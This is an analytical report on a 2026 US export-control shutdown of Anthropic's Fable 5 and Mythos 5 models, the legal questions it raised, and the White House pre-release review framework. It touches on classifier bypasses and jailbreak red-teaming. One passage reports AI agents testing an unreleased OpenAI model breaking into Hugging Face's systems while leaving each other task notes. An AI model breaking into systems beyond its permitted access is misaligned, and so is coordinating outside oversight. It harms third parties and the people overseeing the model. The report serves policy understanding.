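Anthropic had already worked with U.S. officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so its first promise mostly extends that work. Its promise on bypasses more directly addresses what went wrong in June, when a finding reached the Treasury secretary through an investor's chief executive.

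The company also began drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the scale had been agreed before June 12, both sides could have based their arguments on it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. Officials would still need to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

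### How far access returned

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Reports differ about Mythos 5. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that both models were back worldwide, and a short notice Anthropic added to its announcement that day could give the same impression.

According to the announcement, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the U.S. organisations that the government approved on June 26, and was still working with officials to readmit its other partners in the U.S. and abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also describes Mythos 5 as limited to selected U.S. organisations, so McCann's account is wrong about that model.

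On June 9 every organisation with Mythos Preview, including those overseas, was entitled to move to Mythos 5. After June 30 no export order blocked the foreign organisations, but they still had to wait for Anthropic and the government to agree on who could return. The government therefore still had a say over access after dropping the licence requirement. On October 6 Anthropic opened a larger programme with three access tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them. By then the programme offered a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

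### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 was offline for between 18 and 19 days, more than five times as long as it had been available. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. The approved users of Mythos 5 waited two weeks for permission, and partners outside the approved group waited longer. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which presumably counts everyone who could have used it rather than those who tried it in its first three days.

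Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. She did not estimate how many repairs the shutdown delayed. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, the loss was limited, because defenders could still use those models for the same routine work. They lost help with the harder work that only a Mythos-class model could do, and the organisations in Project Glasswing had the most of it.

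Politicians abroad treated the shutdown as a warning about dependence. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, the member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Nolan reports that the episode intensified calls for sovereign AI, meaning models and computers under a country's own control. These statements show that allies noticed they had received no exemption, though not that any government changed its supplier.

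The five senators who wrote to the administration in August feared that customers would turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The lab was on a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that face special export restrictions. The senators did not name it or rule out other causes, so the rise is weak evidence of harm to American companies. Their argument about predictability is stronger, because a business that has seen a leading model become unavailable in one evening has reason to keep a second supplier.

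The government could point to the new classifier and Anthropic's promises as benefits of the order. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result before the shutdown, so one can only guess whether the order prevented any attacks. It is also unclear whether the improvements required a shutdown, since a company can retrain a classifier while a model is running, or withdraw only the functions at issue.

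### The Legion lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. According to NDTV, it told the court that the order had cut off its software developers in Canada and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up.

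Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and asked the judge to cancel the order. It said it would also seek a preliminary ruling to stop the government from enforcing the order in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party, and while the case was pending it publicly thanked the administration for working with it to resolve the matter. Anthropic had reasons to negotiate and more to lose by suing than a customer did, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed the government's consent to restore its best models.

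Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, so Legion had no order left to overturn. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 on July 7, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

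## Does export law cover a model that stays on its developer's servers?

Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the internet and never received a copy of either model. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to cut off foreigners' access. The legality of his order depends largely on whether a company can export a model without giving anyone a copy.

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter covered four kinds of transaction: sending or taking a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. These are standard export-control terms, and none obviously describes answering a prompt. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, reads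 the letter as treating API access as a "release" of the model. Anthropic also assumed that the order covered all access, which was the cautious reading given the threat of criminal penalties.

### Weights

Commerce would have had a stronger legal case if it had restricted only the weights. Nobody can run a model without its weights, so they fit the regulations' definition of technology well. Rozenshtein calls them the technology item itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. BIS had also classified the weights of advanced closed models as technology in January 2025, under ECCN 4E091 (the E denotes the control list's technology group).

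Lutnick's letter named the two models without singling out their weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology mentions "models," but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a large language model.

A control on weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees at Anthropic who work with the weights. A Canadian employee who only uses the model in a chat window to draft emails doesn't receive the weights, just as a customer doesn't. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and in the long run would make it hard for American AI companies to hire foreign talent.

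On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions but kept the restrictions for most foreign customers. The restrictions on employees had the firmest legal basis of any part of the order, and those on customers had the weakest.

### Outputs

Export law more plausibly covers a model's outputs than the model itself, because outputs leave the developer's servers. Rozenshtein notes that export law already covers some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and that information necessary to develop or use those items counts as technology. If Fable 5 produces such information for a user in Brazil, Anthropic has arguably sent technology to Brazil. If the user is a Brazilian visiting Boston, Anthropic has arguably released technology to a foreign person. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that this theory would avoid the dispute over release,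 because the user plainly receives the answer.

But Lutnick did not rely on this theory. According to the essay, he restricted the models and not any category of answers. Mayer Brown adds that he identified no controlled item that the models help people develop, produce or use. Unless such an item is identified, nobody can tell which answers need a licence. For example, a list of flaws in a hospital's billing software could help an attacker or the hospital's own staff, and whether the list is necessary for a controlled tool depends on which tool Commerce has in mind.

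Even if Commerce named an item, the theory would justify blocking only the answers that relate to it. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The essay also objects on legal grounds that an answer does not exist until someone requests it, so cutting off a customer in case he asks for one controls potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

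Mayer Brown thinks the letter could still be read narrowly, as an attempt to address what these two models could produce for an attacker. On that reading, Commerce was not claiming authority over AI models in general, and the precedent would be less of a threat to most other AI companies.

### Use

Most of Anthropic's users only sent prompts and read the replies. The legal analysis depends on whether the user is abroad or in the United States.

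To treat a Toronto user's access as an export, Commerce has to show that Anthropic sent or took the model out of the United States. The weights stay on Anthropic's server, and only text crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote access to cloud software is a service rather than an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. For example, a Spanish architect who designs a bridge with software on an American server gets the drawings but not the program. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

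BIS can change its position, since an advisory opinion is not a regulation. Lutnick wrote to only one company, though, and the opinions remained in place for others. In June 2026, another AI company with customers in Toronto could still cite them, although it had less reason to rely on them. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS extends the letter's reasoning, any company offering AI products through the cloud could face the same treatment, especially one whose security tools find software flaws.

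When a Canadian in Chicago uses the model, nothing crosses a border, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule. Section 734.13(b) of the regulations, as quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay, covers "any release in the United States of 'technology' or source code" to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief glimpse of an item may not count as a release, and that "potential access" does not count because the person has not yet learned anything about the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer, but not the weights, the architecture or the source code.

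BIS's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Section 734.13(a)(2) leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in Chicago a working copy of a controlled program without making a deemed export, as long as it withholds the source code. Anthropic's users had less than that employee would, because they had no copy of the model.

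Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026, as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked authority over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an agency's authority rather than to supply authority it lacks.

Treating use as release could also work against Commerce. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could invoke section 734.7, which excludes published software and technology from the regulations. That argument would ordinarily fail for Fable 5 because Anthropic never published the weights. But if every answer released the model, Anthropic had been releasing it since June 9 to anyone who signed up, which looks much like publication. Commerce could reply that customers have to accept terms of use, whereas section 734.7 requires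 that people be free to pass the material on. The argument does not help with Mythos 5, because only chosen organisations could use it.

### The government's best case

The strongest policy argument for the order is that a foreign intelligence service wants a model's abilities and can use them to break into networks even without the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that access to a capability crosses the border, rather than possession of a technology, and that officials increasingly regard this access as a strategically important transfer. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but a weaker reason to think it has already done so in a statute about exporting items.

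In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials conclude that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, Loveless argues, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and examine the technical merits later. This argument supports the speed of the order, but it assumes that a deemed export was taking place.

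The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue that access to a model amounts to release because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign AI laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way, so it would find it awkward to tell a court that its customers receive none of the technology.

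The essay responds by comparing distillation to working backwards from object code to source code, which an expert can do, although it is difficult and inefficient. BIS still lets companies share object code with foreign employees, so Commerce would have to explain why it treats distillation, which is also laborious, more strictly.

The distillation argument also applies only to people who collect answers in bulk. If a rival needed a million answers, a customer who sent 50 requests a day would take almost 55 years to collect them. Rivals can divide the work among thousands of accounts, so a developer has to look for coordinated use. That is a reason to monitor accounts and limit volume, but not to cut off a hospital in Canada. Other hosted models can be distilled too. If the argument were correct, nearly every hosted AI service with foreign customers would be exporting technology, though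 most would need no licence until BIS listed their models or sent them a letter.

### The powers Lutnick cited

Even if using a model is an export, Commerce needs a legal basis for requiring a licence. Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the export regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as legal bases.

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence bodies and activities only in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It allows Commerce to act by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, under a similar power over weapons of mass destruction. Those letters dealt with specific customers, and public restrictions often followed.

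Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign person in the world. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute is a close ally's testing body and seems an unlikely route to Chinese military intelligence.

Commerce could defend the breadth of the order as a precaution against users who hide their identity. Anthropic did not check its users' nationality, so a Chinese agency might open an account through a company in Brazil. But the agency could also pose as an American company, and Lutnick's order did not restrict Americans. Mayer Brown accepts that, given the models' reported offensive abilities, the public record offers some factual basis for finding a risk. The Harvard Law Review essay notes, however, that Lutnick did not explain which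 military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

ECRA's section 4817(b)(1) suits a worldwide order better because it is not tied to a list of countries. It also lists informing a person that a licence is required as one way to impose interim controls, which is the best textual support for what Lutnick did.

However, the section applies to technologies the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process before treating the two models as emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it. They also asked whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control to other developers.

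Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

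Kessler's answer works for section 744.22, which provides for private letters, but it does not explain how the two models were identified as emerging technology under section 4817. Lutnick's order was immediate and worldwide, and neither section clearly allows both at once. Section 744.22 lets the government act quickly but concerns particular users, while section 4817 permits a broad control only after the government has identified the technology.

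### Other legal routes

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with certain technical features in the 0Y521 series, the control list's temporary category. BIS added software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images to the series in January 2020, and required a licence to send it to any country except Canada. A listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it.

A 0Y521 listing would be public and apply to every developer whose model fit the description, which would answer one objection to the June order. Arthur Rothrock, chief executive of the software company Legion LegalTech, sued partly because he saw nothing to stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

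But putting a model on the list does not settle what counts as exporting it. If answering a prompt is not a release, a listing restricts the weights file and the foreign employees who work with it, but not customers' use of the model. ECCN 4E091 had the same limitation, so enforcing it would not have produced the result Lutnick wanted. The Harvard Law Review essay rules out that entry on the grounds that the AI Diffusion Rule was repealed in May 2025, but the entry stayed on the list until November 2026.

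Section 744.6 of the export regulations can apply even when nothing is exported, because it restricts services as well as items. It requires an American company to get a licence for services that it knows will support military-intelligence users in the listed countries. Answering prompts for Russia's GRU would be such a service, even if the model never left its server. But this power would justify cutting off only those users, and Mayer Brown does not mention it among the letter's grounds.

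Sanctions law also covers services. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of the resulting sanctions. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Under IEEPA, the government would not have to prove that any technology had been transferred.

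The Harvard Law Review essay considers IEEPA an even weaker legal basis than export law. One emergency, declared in Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. The order is aimed at imports, and it requires officials to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. They could hardly designate all Canadian, British and Japanese nationals. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Russia sanctions, which Commerce might cite as a precedent for treating cloud services as exports, rest on a different statute with different wording.

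IEEPA also exempts the exchange of informational materials, such as books and films, under a provision known as the Berman Amendment. According to the essay, Fable 5 and its answers are arguably covered. The government could reasonably reply that OFAC's version of the exemption protects material that already exists, whereas a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. A stored collection of past answers would have a better claim to protection than a subscription to future ones.

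### Legion's claims and the lack of a ruling

Legion put several of these arguments before a federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Legion disputed that cloud access is a release and invoked the exemption for informational materials.

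The developers who lost access worked from Canada, so the cloud opinions mattered more to Legion's case than the exclusion of object code, which applies only to releases inside the United States. The claim about informational materials had an obvious weakness because the exemption limits IEEPA, and Lutnick had acted under ECRA.

Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced a more serious obstacle, because section 4821 of ECRA exempts Commerce's actions under the statute from most of that act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted outside their statutory powers, but courts accept the second argument only in clear cases. A judge might therefore have left the order in place even if he or she thought Legion's reading of "release" was better.

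The court never decided these questions because Legion dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court has ruled on whether export law covers the use of a hosted model. Anthropic's lawsuits against the government concern the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) expects courts to face such questions more often, but suggests that a company in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results by negotiating. If developers negotiate, the question could remain unresolved for years. A customer can sue, as Legion did, but Commerce can end the case by withdrawing the order.

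Commerce has not conceded that it lacked authority. When Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and again referred to their "deemed export", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next AI company cooperate with its voluntary review of new models. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The interim rule that BIS issued in November 2026 controls remote use of advanced chips, which is a different service from answering prompts with a finished model.

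## How does the government's review of unreleased models work?

The review raised at Kessler's hearing is formally voluntary. A developer can let the government examine a new model before release, and the two sides then choose which organisations get early access. On June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump ordered officials to create the review. They completed the rules by August 1 but did not publish them. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had gone through an improvised version of the process.

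### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

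Clause (a) determines which models the review covers. The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

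Officials test what a model can do, which avoids the main fault of the computing thresholds in Biden's order and ECCN 4E091. Those thresholds measured ability only indirectly. But developers could tell in advance whether they would cross them, and they do not know what is in the NSA's tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that companies may not be able to tell beforehand whether a model qualifies, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. De Mooy suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a simple screen that tells developers whether to expect a review. Export control has long worked this way. For example, exporters of encryption products could look up the key length that triggered the rules, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

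Ropes & Gray also note that Trump put an intelligence agency in charge of this decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect foreign developers' home governments may object to handing a model to a U.S. intelligence agency. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could use the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

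The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify under clause (a), even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

Clause (b) describes three things a developer can do under the voluntary framework. The developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks. It can also work with the government to choose those partners.

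The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, although many news accounts count them from the public release. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's access could begin on August 2, 60 days before the public launch. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last, so the 30 days do not cap the total delay. They are also a maximum, and officials could finish in a week.

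According to the website Best AI Tools, a weak source for the figure, an early proposal would have required companies to submit models 90 days before public release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a stronger source, reports that the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and a stronger model, Astra, by September 9, so the proposed 90 days would have been longer than the interval between the two releases.

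Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the clause does not limit any powers officials have under other laws. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act for his June 12 letter, so he did not need section 3. A developer could not enforce clause (c) in court, because under section 5 the order gives nobody enforceable rights against the government.

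Section 2 shows that early access is meant to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic had tried to do with Project Glasswing, with the government now helping to choose who gets access. The section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and distribute fixes.

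The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the plan. The review will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. Storing sensitive details about unreleased models in federal systems gives hackers a new target. Trump also provided no new money for the work.

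### GPT-5.6

OpenAI started showing GPT-5.6 to officials around late May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman told his staff the company would first release the model to a small group because the government had asked it to, according to The Information. He also spoke that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios.

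An anonymous source also told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described this as the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed the request itself in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its announcement of June 26.

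That day about 20 companies got hosted access to the model's three versions, the largest of which is called Sol. Accounts of who chose these companies differ. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not official approval of each customer. According to OpenAI's description in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company sent names and the government responded with feedback. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI made the first selection and officials could object. Nobody has published the list or said whether officials rejected any names.

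Most of what is known about the tests comes from OpenAI. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about a month on 1,000 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards by hand, and they continued during the preview. When OpenAI tested Sol's hacking ability on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety policy. The company acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

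CAISI ran the government's tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to one source in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). CAISI's findings would be a useful check on OpenAI's, but De Mooy notes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments.

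Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that anyone could use GPT-5.6 from July 9. It released the model on schedule, after a limited preview of 13 days. The same source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that Trump's order ruled out mandatory licensing.

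The release of GPT-5.6 broadly followed the sequence in the order. The government had the model for about a month, then trusted partners got it, and then the public did. About six weeks passed between the first demonstration and the public launch. The NSA could not have designated GPT-5.6 as a covered model in the usual way, because the agencies still had until August to produce the benchmark. Officials instead compared it with Mythos and decided that it needed a review.

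OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement. It wrote that government control of access should not become the "long-term default" because such control kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability while the company helped officials design a repeatable process.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, an unnamed White House official said the framework was complete and that officials were discussing next steps with industry. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies had not seen the details before the meeting on August 4. Both reports could be true if officials changed the draft after the companies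 commented and did not show them the new version.

Staff presented the framework at the White House on August 4 to companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The companies had to rely largely on memory afterwards because officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

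Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

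Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing several people briefed on the meetings, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It is unclear from the published reports whether "national security risks" include biological weapons, which the order's benchmark leaves out. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to officials telling companies "you know when you're making a new" frontier model.

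The largest companies can ask officials what a vague definition means, so it is less of a problem for them. A smaller developer that was not at the meeting might not know whether to ask. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in industry expected such firms to stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. Axios' sources thought the review would not cover many companies with less advanced systems.

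The framework also excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some worried that customers would prefer closed models seen as "government-approved".

Officials from several parts of the government review each model. During the 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have only limited access. To Nolan, this seems to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the review would partly address companies' internal use of models before release, which many earlier proposals did not cover. It would also be a burden on AI companies, because they use their newest models for their own programming and research.

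The limits would still apply late in development. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems. It also misses accidents that happen earlier in development. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing weights. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when automated agents testing an unreleased model began leaving each other notes about their tasks. A review that starts a month before launch could not have prevented this. Axios also reports that the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

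No published account explains what happens when the 30 days end. De Mooy pointed out just after the August meeting that the GPT-5.6 case had left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens if officials do not finish in time. She proposes that each review should end in one of five results: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Without such a list, a company that hears nothing by day 30 has to guess whether officials consent to the release.

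It is also unclear who the trusted partners are and whether they can include foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on Fable 5 before its release in June, but Conner lists as an open question whether the framework now prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

### Launches since August, and the September Accord

Trump's order does not require the government or developers to disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. Outsiders mostly learn of a review when a company chooses to mention it. Google, for example, said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A model may have been reviewed even if its developer announced nothing.

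OpenAI's Astra is the clearest test of the framework in its first weeks. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's highest cyber risk level, which GPT-5.6 had not reached, so a review aimed at cyber capabilities should have covered it. But its release does not show whether the NSA designated it, how long officials had it, or whether they asked for changes. Axios reported in September, after Astra's release, that its sources still did not know how companies were supposed to approach the government or who would examine their models. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what resulted. These figures would show whether the framework was in regular use without revealing any model's weaknesses.

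On September 29, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised four layers of oversight, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

- controls within the company, during both training and deployment, on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and on models that break into other systems;
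- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

None of the four involves giving the government a model, so the Accord does not extend the review or resolve the questions about it. It does address dangers outside the scope of the NSA's benchmark, as well as training, which is over by the time officials receive a nearly finished model. If the companies keep their promises, their auditors could catch an accident like the Hugging Face breach earlier than the government could.

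The promises are loose, however. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", and the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. On October 4 he also announced a group of senior officials, led by the director of national intelligence and three others, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

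### What could a company refuse?

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary "in name only". He accepts that no single step amounted to licensing. Officials pulled Anthropic's models from the market, two weeks later asked OpenAI to hold back its own, and then wrote secret rules for future releases. But he concludes that together these steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it.

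Critics with very different politics agree that the review is not voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" likely to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. A June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, called the order an involuntary system of preapproval. De Mooy thinks developers have probably gone along because resisting would be worse for them than complying.

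The White House, however, has said that companies decide. One way to judge between the two accounts is to ask what a developer could have refused, and what the consequences would have been.

A company can lawfully refuse to enter the review. De Mooy, although critical of the process, agrees that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models under it, though she mentions the Defense Production Act as a possible exception. The Congressional Research Service's concern about developers who decline also assumes they are free to do so. A company that is far behind the frontier, or that publishes its weights, probably loses nothing by refusing.

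The precedent discourages developers of leading closed models from refusing a government request. When Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 at officials' request, the government issued a compulsory order within hours. This is only one case, and it concerned a known bypass in a model already on the market, so it does not show what would happen to a company that declined a routine review. But OpenAI received its own request while Fable 5 was offline and nobody knew when it would return.

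OpenAI could also have refused the limit of about 20 customers. No law prevented it from opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and Altman wrote that this had been the plan. To stop the launch, Lutnick would have needed another export order, with the same doubtful legal basis for a hosted model as the first. But a court could have taken months to resolve those doubts, and OpenAI's best model might have been unavailable in the meantime. Delaying by a couple of weeks was safer, even if OpenAI expected to win in court.

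The order does not require a developer to wait past day 30. But a developer that launched on day 31 over officials' objections would face the same risk of an export order and would need their goodwill for its next model. Kessler's reminder in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" suggests that officials want companies to consider this risk.

The White House is therefore right about the law, but Conner better describes the choice facing the few companies with the most capable closed models. His case is weaker where he treats the reported "green light" for GPT-5.6 as proof that the government now approves releases. That report came from one anonymous source, and the White House denied it. OpenAI's own statement that it limited the launch at the government's request is better evidence.

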